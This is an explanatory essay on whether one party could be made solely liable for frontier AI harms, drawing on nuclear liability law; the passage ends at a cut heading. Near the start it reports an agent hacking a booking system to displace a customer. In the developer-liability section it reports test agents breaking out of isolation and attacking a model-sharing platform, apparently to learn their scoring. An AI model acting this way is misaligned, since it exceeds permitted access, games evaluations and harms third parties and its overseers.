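# Who Would Be the Single Liable Operator for Harms from Frontier AI?

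## What channeling liability means, and who the candidates are

Channeling liability means directing legal responsibility for an accident, or its cost, to one party that lawmakers have chosen in advance. The best-known example is nuclear power. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, most nuclear liability laws require victims of a reactor accident to bring all their claims against the plant's operator, whatever the cause, and bar them from suing the firms that built or supplied the plant.

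Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a similar rule for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, with the developer taking the role of the operator. But several firms usually handle an AI system before it reaches the people it might hurt. If the system does great harm to strangers who never bought it or agreed to its terms, could the law designate one party in advance as liable?

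Present law does not channel liability for AI harms to a single party. In August 2026 Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, described an Australian user who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. Axios noted that responsibility for an agent's actions can fall on the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customized and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that victims can rarely trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

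Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). This denies the defense to every party but does not determine which of them is liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability across the chain. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), California's lawsuit against OpenAI is testing how well laws written for human conduct can deal with the acts of models and agents after the fact.

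### The basic rules of liability

Many accident cases depend on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a motorist who causes a fatal crash while looking at a phone. The person suing must ordinarily prove that the motorist owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the motorist could reasonably have anticipated.

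Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. If a defective heater burns its buyer, the buyer can recover from the shop that sold it, however careful the shop was. The buyer must still prove the defect. American courts apply a harsher form of strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where plaintiffs need only show that the activity caused the harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely under current law to hold its makers strictly liable. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

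Exclusive liability limits who can be liable. If a faulty pump causes a reactor to leak, the victims can sue the operator but not the pump's manufacturer. Many legislatures have adopted strict liability without making it exclusive, as in ordinary product liability, which lets a victim sue several sellers at once.

Under joint and several liability, any one of several liable parties can be made to pay the victim in full. The Florida Senate's *Senate Staff Analysis and Economic Impact Statement* (2006) describes an example. In 1971 Aloysia Wood was driving a car on a Walt Disney World ride when her fiancé rammed it from behind. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, and set the damages at $75,000. The court ordered Disney to pay 86% of that sum, everything except Wood's own share. Florida completely abolished the rule in April 2006, according to the law firm RumbergerKirk's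 *Potential Exposure Under Florida's Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape*.

A party that has paid victims may have recourse, the right to recover money from someone else who contributed to the harm. Disney, for example, sought a contribution from the fiancé. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would sometimes make the firm deploying an AI system liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake Andersson, explains that the deployer could then pursue the developer for its share. That right may be worth very little if the developer is insolvent.

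A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. The law firm Kennedys describes a California case, *Sills v. City of Los Angeles*, in which a driver on drugs sped through a stop sign and a passenger suffered permanent brain damage. The jury found the city 22% responsible because it had failed to trim bushes that blocked the view. The driver was judgment-proof, so the city had to pay the whole $2.16 million.

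Liability also deters a firm less when the firm can't pay for all the harm it causes, which matters for any scheme that picks one party to pay. Shavell (1986) modeled this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. A risk-neutral firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose no more than *y*, so under strict liability it minimizes *x + p(x)y* and takes too little care. In Shavell's example, a party with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000.

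Suppose a party with $30,000 in assets can spend $3,000 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 12% to 7%. The party ought to take the precaution, because it saves society $5,000 on average. Under strict liability, however, the party skips it, because its own expected saving is only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500. Negligence can give a different result. If courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, skipping it exposes the party to a 12% chance of losing $30,000, an expected cost of $3,600. The party therefore takes the precaution, which costs $3,000 and ends its liability. Shavell proved that the problem is less pronounced under negligence than under strict liability, though a party with few enough assets will be careless under either. Such a party also won't readily buy full insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have had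 to bear.

### Three things "channeling" can mean

The word covers three arrangements, which a law can combine or keep apart.

Channeling liability gives victims a single firm to sue, so they do not have to work out which firm in a long chain was at fault. That firm may not bear the final cost, because it may be able to recover money from others. For example, a deployer that stands in for the developer under the AI LEAD Act is liable to the victim first and can then seek recovery from the developer.

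Channeling can also mean that one party ultimately pays, whomever the victims sue. American nuclear law works roughly like this. Abraham explains in *Nuclear Liability* that a supplier may in principle be liable but the operator covers the bill, an arrangement known as economic channeling.

The strongest version, called legal channeling, bars claims against anyone other than the liable operator, even a party whose carelessness caused the accident. The Paris Convention, a nuclear treaty mainly among Western European states, adopts this approach. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) treats it as essential that "no action may lie against any other person".

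The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill drafted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes and exempt deployers, distributors, cloud providers, users and toolmakers, so long as no frontier developer in the chain controls them. This exemption is narrower than the one in the nuclear model because it covers only liability under the bill itself, and two other clauses preserve every claim that existing law allows. A victim who could prove that a deployer was negligent could still sue the deployer. The bill also allows for more than one liable developer, since where one frontier developer has built on another's model, both are jointly and severally liable. It partly settles who ultimately pays by voiding contracts that would make customers reimburse the developer.

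The three arrangements need separate justifications. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the standard result from the economics of accidents that liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties can each reduce it, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in prevention. Immunity has this drawback, but giving victims a single firm to claim against can avoid it if that firm can recover from the others and they have the money to pay. Sparing victims a search for the right defendant is a good reason to give them a single firm to claim against, but it does not by itself explain why a careless supplier should be protected from claims by the firm that paid them.

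### The parties along the supply chain

Choosing one party is harder for general-purpose AI than for software built to do a single job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that the developer and deployer of a task-specific system often create it together, so both can foresee most of the ways it might do harm. The developer of a general-purpose model releases it before anyone has decided what it will be used for. The chain from development to use has more roles, and more specialized ones, and the developer's work is further removed from the eventual injury.

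The table sets out seven roles. Its entries describe ordinary commercial practice, which a contract or a technical change can alter.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know about the risk | Whether it can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The design and sale of processors | Who its large buyers are; little about the models they run | Generally not, once it has sold the chips |
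| Cloud provider | Rented servers, storage and networks, and who may hold an account | The customer's identity, the amount of computing and any complaints; usually not what the model is doing | Yes, by suspending the account, if it learns of the trouble; the customer may be able to move elsewhere |
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards, testing and terms of access | The most about the model's abilities and failures; less about each place of use | Yes, while it runs the model behind its own interface; not on other people's copies |
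| Modifier | Later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning | What it changed and what its own tests found; little about the original training | Only if it runs the changed model or controls access to it |
| Host of downloadable models | The listing and distribution of model files | The published description and the number of downloads; rarely what downloaders do | It can remove a file but cannot recall copies |
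| Deployer | The system's tasks, tools and permissions, and how staff supervise it | The setting and the people exposed; for the model's hidden flaws it depends on others | Yes, within its own service, if it notices in time |
| User | The instruction or goal | Its own purpose; little about flaws that arose earlier in the chain | Often its own task, but not the service |

The actors who know most about an AI system are not always the ones who can control it. The developer knows the most about the model, while the deployer knows where the system is working and what it has permission to access. A cloud provider may be able to switch the system off but not know that there is a reason to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that no single actor in the chain from developer to user fully understands how the whole system works. It adds that one chain can contain several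 deployers, working in sequence or side by side, so "the deployer" may be more than one firm.

These are roles, and a single company can fill several of them. A developer that sells its own chatbot is also a deployer, and the AI LEAD Act text on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website expressly includes developers in its definition of "deployer." A company's role can also vary by event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which coded 1,901 AI incidents, defined the deployer as whoever used the system under its own authority in the use that led to the harm. By that definition, a developer running an experiment on an unreleased model is the deployer in that experiment. This matters in practice because harm has already occurred during testing, before any customer was involved. Such cases are among the recent agent incidents that *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links to Europe's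 renewed debate over liability.

A statute's definitions can therefore determine the outcome of a case before anyone discusses fault. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a second model bill for the same institute, defines a deployer as anyone who "uses, operates, integrates, or makes available" a frontier model. Read literally, that includes an ordinary user. The bill's definition of "distributor" includes firms that host models, resell them or fine-tune them for resale, so a website that stores files and a company that retrains a model can both be distributors. A law that made the deployer or the distributor the single liable party would need much more precise definitions.

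### A worked case

An invented case, with invented amounts, helps to compare the rules. A developer keeps a frontier model on its own machines and sells access to it through an online interface. A second firm, the modifier, uses that interface to fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of freight and payment work. A third firm, the deployer, builds the fine-tuned model into an agent that handles orders for its customers. The agent's software runs on servers the deployer rents from a cloud provider, and it calls the model through the developer's interface.

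The agent then corrupts shipping and payment records at thousands of businesses that have no contract with any of the four firms. The damage to these businesses is $12 billion. From assets and insurance combined, the developer can pay $20 billion, the modifier $50 million, the deployer $2 billion and the cloud provider $400 million.

Nobody has yet established why the agent did it. The cause may be the original training, the fine-tuning, the permissions the deployer gave the agent, or a combination that none of the firms had tested.

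## How nuclear law makes one operator pay and protects its suppliers

The treaties that cover much of Europe and many other countries protect nuclear suppliers through legal channeling, while the United States uses economic channeling. In both systems, a firm that carelessly makes a faulty part usually pays the victims nothing.

### Legal channeling in the Paris and Vienna Conventions

A public authority decides who the operator is, normally before any accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), the consolidated text of the treaty, defines the operator as the person whom the competent public authority has "designated or recognised" as such. The *Consolidated Text of the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997), a parallel treaty developed under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),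 has nearly the same definition, and there the state where the installation stands makes the designation. A court hearing a claim can therefore look up the designation instead of working out who owned the reactor, who designed it or whose employee made the mistake.

Victims must prove that a nuclear incident at the installation, or one involving material that came from it, caused their damage, but they do not have to prove that the operator was careless. The Vienna Convention calls the operator's liability "absolute," but an operator can escape it by proving that the damage was directly due to war or insurrection. If national law allows, a court can reduce the award to a victim whose own gross negligence contributed to the damage.

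Under the Paris Convention, a victim can claim only against the operator or, where national law permits, the operator's insurer. The Vienna Convention has the same rule. Both treaties make small exceptions. They leave certain international transport agreements in force, and they preserve the liability of an individual who deliberately causes damage that the operator does not have to cover, such as damage to the plant itself. The Paris Convention also protects the operator by barring victims from using ordinary tort law to recover more from the operator than the treaty allows.

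An operator that has paid victims can recover the money only from a party that expressly agreed to this in a contract, or from an individual who intended to cause nuclear damage. Even gross negligence by a supplier is not enough. After sabotage, the treaties allow a claim against the saboteur but not against the saboteur's employer. An operator with enough bargaining power can ask a supplier to accept liability in the supply contract, but victims still cannot sue the supplier.

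The rules for transport determine when liability passes from one operator to another. When a power plant sends spent fuel to a reprocessing plant, for example, the two operators can agree in writing on when the receiver becomes liable. If they do not, liability passes when the receiver takes charge of the fuel. The Paris Convention also requires the receiver to have a direct economic interest in the material, which stops a sender from paying an unconnected operator to take on the liability. The liable operator must normally give the carrier a certificate naming it and describing its insurance. The public authority confirms on the certificate that the named party is an operator.

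A carrier can take the operator's place, but only at the carrier's request, with the operator's consent and by an official decision. Under the Vienna Convention, firms that handle radioactive waste have the same option.

Under the Paris Convention, if nuclear fuel has been in several installations and causes damage while in one of them, the operators that held it earlier are not liable. On a plain reading, if one plant mishandles a fuel rod and another plant later has an accident with it, only the second plant's operator is liable to the victims. The receiving operator therefore has a strong reason to inspect what it accepts, or to demand a contractual right to recover its losses.

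More than one operator can be liable for the same damage, for example when a ship carries material from two plants. The Paris Convention then makes the operators jointly and severally liable. The Vienna Convention does so only where no one can reasonably separate the damage that each operator caused. Each operator's liability still has its own limit. "Exclusive" liability therefore sometimes falls on a small group of operators, but the treaties consistently exclude claims against firms that are not operators.

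Because this arrangement protects suppliers, victims depend on the operator's ability to pay. Both treaties require operators to carry insurance or other financial security, and the Paris Convention sets the normal minimum liability at €700 million per incident. Under the Vienna Convention, if the operator's security falls short, the state must cover the difference up to the operator's liability limit.

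### Economic channeling in the United States

The American law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, leaves suppliers open to claims but arranges for someone else to pay those claims. The insurance and indemnity cover "anyone liable," according to the *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021) by the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group, a group of companies that work for the Department of Energy, including Westinghouse, Bechtel and Fluor. Under what insurers call "omnibus" coverage, a policy that the plant's owner buys also protects the firms that designed the plant, built it and supplied its parts.

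Compensation for an accident at a commercial nuclear power plant comes in layers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (last updated in 2025), the owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private liability insurance from a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year.

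If the damage exceeds $500 million, a second layer divides the excess equally among all power reactors of at least 100 megawatts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Reactor owners pay these shares, called retrospective premiums, only after an accident, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the layer can supply about $15 billion.

For damage *D* of between $500 million and about $15.5 billion, the owner of each reactor pays

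(*D* − $500 million) ÷ 95.

Damage of $3 billion would cost owners about $26 million per reactor, regardless of which reactor had the accident. If a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers, owners can also owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. That would add about $750 million and bring the total to just over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has committed to decide whether further relief is necessary.

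*Compensating Nuclear Damage* (Faure and Vanden Borre, 2008) traces how the industry came to carry this cost. In 1957 the operator's layer was only $60 million, and the federal government backed it with another $500 million. A 1975 revision began to replace the public money with retrospective premiums from the industry. The government still indemnifies the Department of Energy's own contractors, many of whom work on weapons sites and nuclear waste.

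The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how the system works on a modest scale. Private insurers had $140 million available. The NRC reports that they advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later used the insurance to settle a class action. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, which the private insurance covered without drawing on the industry layer. The last of the litigation ended in 2003.

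Economic channeling also simplifies claims, though it leaves several possible defendants. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group points out that firms covered by the same policy have less reason to blame one another. The Price-Anderson Act gathers the claims in one federal court, and for a sufficiently serious accident it provides for defendants to waive certain defenses, which makes their liability nearly strict. A legislature can therefore spare victims a long search for the right defendant without giving suppliers immunity.

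### Why the United States and Europe chose differently

Until 1954 the US government or military ran every nuclear facility in the country, and the government was liable for accidents. When Congress opened the industry to private firms, as Abraham recounts, ordinary tort law could have made almost any of them liable, including designers, contractors and manufacturers. Congress needed to persuade these firms to take part, and it could do that with money. Tort law is mostly state law, and omnibus coverage let Congress leave much of it in place while removing most of the firms' financial risk.

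American suppliers also wanted to sell reactors in Western Europe but feared claims for accidents there, and an American insurance scheme would not clearly protect them from lawsuits in European courts. In 1959 a report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, proposed removing suppliers' liability altogether. European governments wanted common rules for an industry whose accidents could cross borders, and the preamble to the Paris Convention gives this as one of its purposes. A treaty that named one liable party protected suppliers and gave governments common rules.

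The Harvard report argued that liability should pass to the operator on delivery because the supplier then loses control over its goods. Abraham notes that no other industry had excluded its suppliers from liability in this way. The argument is convincing when the operator installs a sound part badly or fails to maintain it. It is less convincing when the part has a hidden flaw, since the supplier had full control when the flaw was easiest to prevent. Exempting the supplier in such cases has to be justified on other grounds, such as insurance and suppliers' willingness to build.

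The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, adopted in 1997, brought the two systems together. A country can take part through the Paris or Vienna Convention or through a national law that meets the terms of an annex. Under one clause of the annex, which fits the United States, a national law qualifies if it existed at the start of 1995, imposes strict liability for serious accidents, guarantees a large minimum sum and indemnifies anyone other than the operator who is legally liable. The United States could therefore join without barring claims against suppliers. It ratified the treaty in 2008, and the treaty took effect in 2015.

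Faure and Vanden Borre explain that the US law implementing the treaty requires nuclear suppliers to help fund the country's contribution to the international compensation fund. A supplier can thus be protected from victims' claims and still pay part of the cost of accidents.

### A defective valve under both systems

Suppose a manufacturer sells a power plant a valve with a hidden crack. The valve fails, the reactor releases radioactive material, and people and businesses nearby suffer $600 million of damage. The manufacturer was careless but did not intend any harm. The supply contract does not specify who pays for nuclear accidents.

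If the plant is in a country that applies the Paris Convention, the victims sue the operator, or its insurer directly if national law allows. They have to prove that the release caused their losses, but not that anyone should have noticed the crack. They cannot sue the manufacturer, even if they have an internal memo proving that it knew its inspections were poor. The damage is below the €700 million minimum, so the operator and its insurer must cover all of it. The operator cannot recover the money from the manufacturer, because their contract doesn't provide for it and nobody meant to cause harm.

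If the plant is in the United States, the victims can sue both the operator and the manufacturer, and a court may find the manufacturer liable. But the site's insurance pays the first $500 million, whichever company is liable. The industry layer pays the remaining $100 million, at about $1.05 million per reactor, so the manufacturer pays nothing from its own funds.

The American operator has little to recover from the manufacturer. The insurers can't readily recover from it either, because they also insure the manufacturer, and insurers generally cannot sue their own insured for a loss the policy covers. According to the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group, Congress rejected a provision in 1988 that would have allowed recovery from Energy Department contractors for "gross negligence" or "willful misconduct," and dropped a similar proposal in 2005.

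After an accident, the American owner of a single reactor would contribute the same $1.05 million toward public damages as every other owner, apart from the premiums it has already paid. Its larger losses would be at the site itself, where the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of separate property insurance to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up the plant. This form of economic channeling spreads the cost of an accident across the industry, so the operator whose plant failed pays for only a fraction of the damage to the public.

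If a worker at the valve factory had instead cracked the valve on purpose, intending to cause a release, the operator would still have to pay the victims under the Paris Convention, but it would have the right to seek repayment from the worker. A worker is very unlikely to have $600 million, so this right would do more to express blame than to recover money.

### India's right of recourse against suppliers

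For fifteen years, India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 made the operator strictly liable to victims, as the treaties do, but unlike them gave the operator a broad right to recover from suppliers afterwards. *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* (Toppo, 2025) lists three grounds for recovery: a contract that provided for it, an act intended to cause damage, and the supply of defective equipment or materials. Under the third, an Indian operator could have made the valve manufacturer pay. Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025* adds that this right did not depend on the contract.

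India had a particular reason to want this. Its reactor operators were all state-controlled companies, and Abraham points out that foreign suppliers were likely to have far greater resources. Without recourse, the Indian public would have paid for a foreign manufacturer's mistake.

In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the 2010 law with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. It removed defective equipment as a ground for recourse and kept the other two. India's rules on recourse now closely resemble those of the Paris and Vienna Conventions. The table compares how the four sets of rules apply to the careless valve manufacturer.

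| Law | Whom the victims claim against | Who pays them | Whether the operator can recover from the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Vienna Conventions | The operator, or its insurer where national law allows | The operator and its insurer, with state money in some cases | Only if a contract expressly says so |
| US Price-Anderson Act | The operator, the manufacturer or both | The site's insurance, then all reactor owners | Very little to recover, since the same coverage protects both |
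| India's 2010 Act | The operator | The operator up to its limit, then the government | Yes, because the valve was defective |
| India's 2025 Act | The operator | The operator up to its limit, then the government | Only if a contract says so |

In *SHANTI Act*, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright calls the old right "a key factor" in foreign reactor companies' reluctance to enter the Indian market, because it exposed them to open-ended liability. In *Back in Play*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects American firms to be able to compete there now that the right has gone. This is the best evidence that suppliers stay away when they face nuclear liability, but it is imperfect. World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process* notes that India's limits on private participation also held the industry back, and the 2025 law relaxed those limits too. CSIS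 adds that renewable power with storage is usually cheaper than new nuclear plants. If foreign companies now build reactors in India, it will be hard to tell how much the change in liability contributed.

Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, criticizes the reform, arguing that the old clause gave suppliers an important incentive to make safe equipment because they knew they might have to pay. The argument is sound in principle, but India's experience barely tests it, because the clause discouraged foreign companies from selling reactors and so had few chances to make them more careful. South First's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* reports that in 2010 the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), then in opposition, joined the left in resisting attempts to weaken the clause. A BJP-led government later removed it.

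The dispute has now reached India's Supreme Court. Roy's *Courts can override liability caps under SHANTI Act for nuclear accidents* reports that in August 2026 the court asked the government to respond to a petition from retired civil servants and scientists, who argue that exempting suppliers and capping operators' liability weakens the incentive for safety and contradicts earlier rulings on hazardous industries. Chief Justice Surya Kant said that a statutory cap would not stop a constitutional court from awarding fair compensation. His remark was about how much victims can receive and did not settle whether suppliers can be liable. On the day of the hearing, World Nuclear News reported in *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) that the government had opened a consultation on draft rules to carry out the new law.

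### The case for protecting suppliers

The original reason was that private firms might otherwise refuse to build. The 1957 law aimed to make sure money would be available to the public after an accident and to remove barriers to private participation, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the NRC. A valve may earn its manufacturer a few thousand dollars but contribute to billions of dollars of damage. A firm that could lose everything on such a sale has good reason to decline it, or leave the work to a firm with less to lose.

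Another reason was that insurers in the 1950s could offer only a limited amount of cover for any one accident. They had almost no past accidents from which to calculate a premium, and the worst case was enormous. If, for example, insurers could provide $500 million in total and split it equally among separate policies for the operator and four suppliers, victims who won only against the operator could collect only $100 million from its insurance. With one policy for one liable party, or one policy that covers everyone, all $500 million would be available whoever was at fault.

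Even a single operator can be hard to insure. European governments agreed in 2004 to raise operators' minimum liability to €700 million, but Faure and Vanden Borre found that the increase was still not in force in July 2008, partly because operators apparently could not find enough insurance. Requiring every supplier to buy similar cover for the same accident would have made the shortage worse.

Channeling also makes claims simpler. A large nuclear project can involve thousands of contractors and subcontractors. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group says that before 1957 firms had to negotiate indemnity agreements at each level of the contracting chain. Without channeling, a victim's lawyers would have to find the faulty component, trace its maker and prove what the maker did wrong, while each firm in the chain blamed another. The Harvard report also predicted that plaintiffs would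 sue richer suppliers instead of operators. That would be costly for suppliers, but it might be the only way for victims of an underinsured operator to get paid.

Suppliers that are protected from liability may take less care. The Harvard report countered that operators would choose suppliers with the best reputations for quality and safety, and that liability would force operators to maintain high standards. This argument depends on operators being able to judge quality. An operator can test a valve and inspect the factory that makes it. It may be much less able to find a flaw in a reactor's basic design, and if only a few companies in the world sell reactors, it may not be able to switch suppliers easily.

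Critics can also say that the industry no longer needs its protection. In 1957 nuclear power was new, and nobody knew how often reactors would fail. Today insurers have decades of claims to study, and many designers and builders are large, experienced companies. Faure and Vanden Borre trace much of the criticism of the international system to the age of its principles, which date from the early 1960s and have changed little. They see the crucial economic question as whether everyone who helps create the risk, including suppliers, bears the social cost of doing so. Under legal channeling, a supplier bears hardly any of that cost unless it agrees by contract to bear more.

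The nuclear industry replies that, despite its long experience, companies still could not afford the worst accident. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group wrote in 2021 that private firms would still be "extremely reluctant" to do nuclear work for the government without indemnity. It argued that private insurance would cover only part of the risk and that growing exposure to lawsuits had made damages harder to predict. It also warned that if well-resourced companies left, the government might have to rely on contractors with too few assets to pay damages. This last concern is serious because a rule that drives away wealthy suppliers and attracts poor ones could reduce both the care suppliers take and the compensation victims receive.

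The group has an obvious interest, since the government indemnifies its members. It also asserts that there is no evidence that indemnity has made contractors careless, but serious accidents are so rare that such evidence would be hard to find. It points to other ways of disciplining contractors, such as civil and criminal penalties, lower fees and exclusion from future contracts. These are substitutes for liability when the government is the customer and can watch the work closely. A private operator can lower fees and withhold future contracts, but it cannot impose civil or criminal penalties.

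These reasons support protecting suppliers from ruinous and uninsurable claims, but they give much weaker support to excusing a grossly careless supplier entirely. A law could let the operator recover up to a fixed sum from such a supplier, and an insurer could price that risk. Contractors object that "gross negligence" is too vague to rely on, but a cap would limit what they could lose from that vagueness. The same question arises for AI's cloud and chip suppliers, though the facts about insurance and willingness to supply may be quite different.

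### Why a reactor's operator is easy to name

Nuclear lawmakers could make the operator liable because they already knew who it was. A commercial reactor cannot legally run without a licence, so a regulator has examined the operator and has its name on file before the reactor starts. The NRC's insurance rules apply to licensees for this reason. A regulator can refuse a licence to a firm without adequate insurance.

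A reactor also stays in one place. If radioactive material escapes from it, investigators can usually identify the installation even when they don't yet know which part failed. The Paris Convention allows a country to treat several installations of the same operator on one site as a single installation, which avoids arguments about which building was responsible. The rules become complicated mainly when material leaves the site, because the treaties then need written handovers, insurance certificates and special provisions for carriers. These transport rules work because each piece of fuel is in only one place at a time, so custody can pass from one operator to the next.

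Finally, the operator controls the plant from day to day. It trains the staff, schedules maintenance, replaces worn parts and can shut the reactor down, so it is well placed to act on a warning, even about a part that another firm made. The valve manufacturer may have had no access to the plant for years. An AI developer that keeps a model on its own machines differs from that manufacturer because it still runs the model it supplied.

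## The case for making the developer liable

A developer that runs its own model is in much the same position as a reactor's operator. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

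OpenAI trained the models, set up the test and ran the agents, so a law aimed at developers and a law aimed at whoever runs the system would both apply to it. The only remaining question would be whether OpenAI was at fault, which wouldn't matter under strict liability.

The choice is harder when a second firm builds the model into a product and deploys it. Supporters of developer liability think the developer should still pay, because it can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost and because insurers could monitor a few developers much more closely than thousands of deployers.

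### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists call the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider." Lawfare argues that for an AI agent this is generally the developer, which chooses the training data and can build in safeguards and make the agent easier to oversee. A deployer that reaches the model through an interface can't retrain it. The developer can also fix a flaw once for all its customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect at any one of them could affect thousands of businesses at once.

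Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) argue in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that as a system does more without human help, control over the risk shifts from the user to the producer. Trout draws on their work to argue that a deployer's care matters less as the system becomes more autonomous, because the deployer has fewer decisions to make. It also matters less when the developer knows far more than the deployer, since a deployer can't guard against a failure it has no reason to expect. Trout thinks both conditions hold for catastrophic accidents with frontier models.

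The deployer's care still matters when the system hands some decisions back to people. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* models a manufacturer that chooses how much its AI can handle alone and a user who must sometimes step in. Inattentive users intervene less effectively, which raises the expected harm. The paper uses this model to find the best way to share liability between the two, rather than assign it all to one. A deployer may also know things the developer doesn't, such as which of its payment accounts it would be most damaging for an agent to empty.

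Shavell's formula for the best level of care extends to two firms. Let *d* be what the developer spends on care, *s* what the deployer spends, and *p(d, s)* the probability of an accident that causes a loss *L*. The best outcome for society minimizes

*d* + *s* + *p(d, s)L*.

Exempting the deployer from liability does little harm if extra spending by the deployer barely lowers *p*, but it could do a lot of harm if that spending lowers *p* substantially.

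Suppose the deployer of the invented shipping agent that did $12 billion of damage could have required human approval for large changes to payment records. This would have cost $15 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%, reducing expected damage by $60 million a year. If only the developer is liable, the deployer saves nothing by taking this precaution. Making the deployer strictly liable instead would not be enough either. It has only $2 billion to lose, so the precaution would save it just $10 million a year, less than the precaution costs.

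The developer in this example can pay the whole $12 billion, so it gains the full $60 million if the deployer takes the precaution. It could make human approval a condition of access to the model, or cut its price by $15 million to cover the cost. Developer liability can therefore work even when the deployer has the cheapest precaution, if the developer can check that the deployer is taking it. A developer can realistically do that for a few large customers. With many thousands of customers, it sees their requests to the model but usually can't see what other permissions they have given their agents or whether anyone reads the alerts.

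### Trout's proposal for exclusive liability

Trout's 2024 proposal applies only to what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of money lost, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). For these events, the developer would have strict, exclusive and limited liability and would have to carry insurance.

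The proposal would also remove most defenses based on the victim's conduct, but the developer could still argue that the victim wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage. Trout defends strict liability partly as fair, since a frontier developer creates far more risk for its victims than they create for it. He makes the liability exclusive because, as nuclear lawmakers argued, this reduces litigation and lets insurers concentrate their money on one party's policy.

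Trout argues that capping liability need not weaken the developer's reason to be careful, because bankruptcy already limits what any company can lose. If the law sets the cap well above what the developer could pay from its own funds, and requires it to insure up to the cap, more money is at stake than under ordinary law. He suggests that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. He offers no data for this, and it would be hard to get any.

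Insurance has to be compulsory in this scheme because of the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described, in which a developer that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little incentive to prevent it. Trout adds that the developer moving fastest may well be the one that most underestimates the danger. If insurance is required, that developer has to pay a premium this year instead of relying on its own optimistic guess about a distant loss. A mandate also stops the safest developers from leaving the insurance pool, which would raise premiums for those that remain.

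The 2024 proposal does not settle whether a developer that has paid victims could recover money from a careless deployer. The nuclear treaties mostly forbid such claims. Trout and colleagues, however, use "exclusive" more loosely, to mean that the law limits whom victims can sue but generally lets the party that pays pursue others. An AI law of this kind would give deployers a reason to take care, since the developer could sue them for carelessness. The companies would also argue about what went wrong in a later lawsuit, after the victims had been paid. But deployers would again need insurance against the same catastrophe as the developer, which exclusive liability was meant to avoid.

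### Why strict liability suits regulation by insurers

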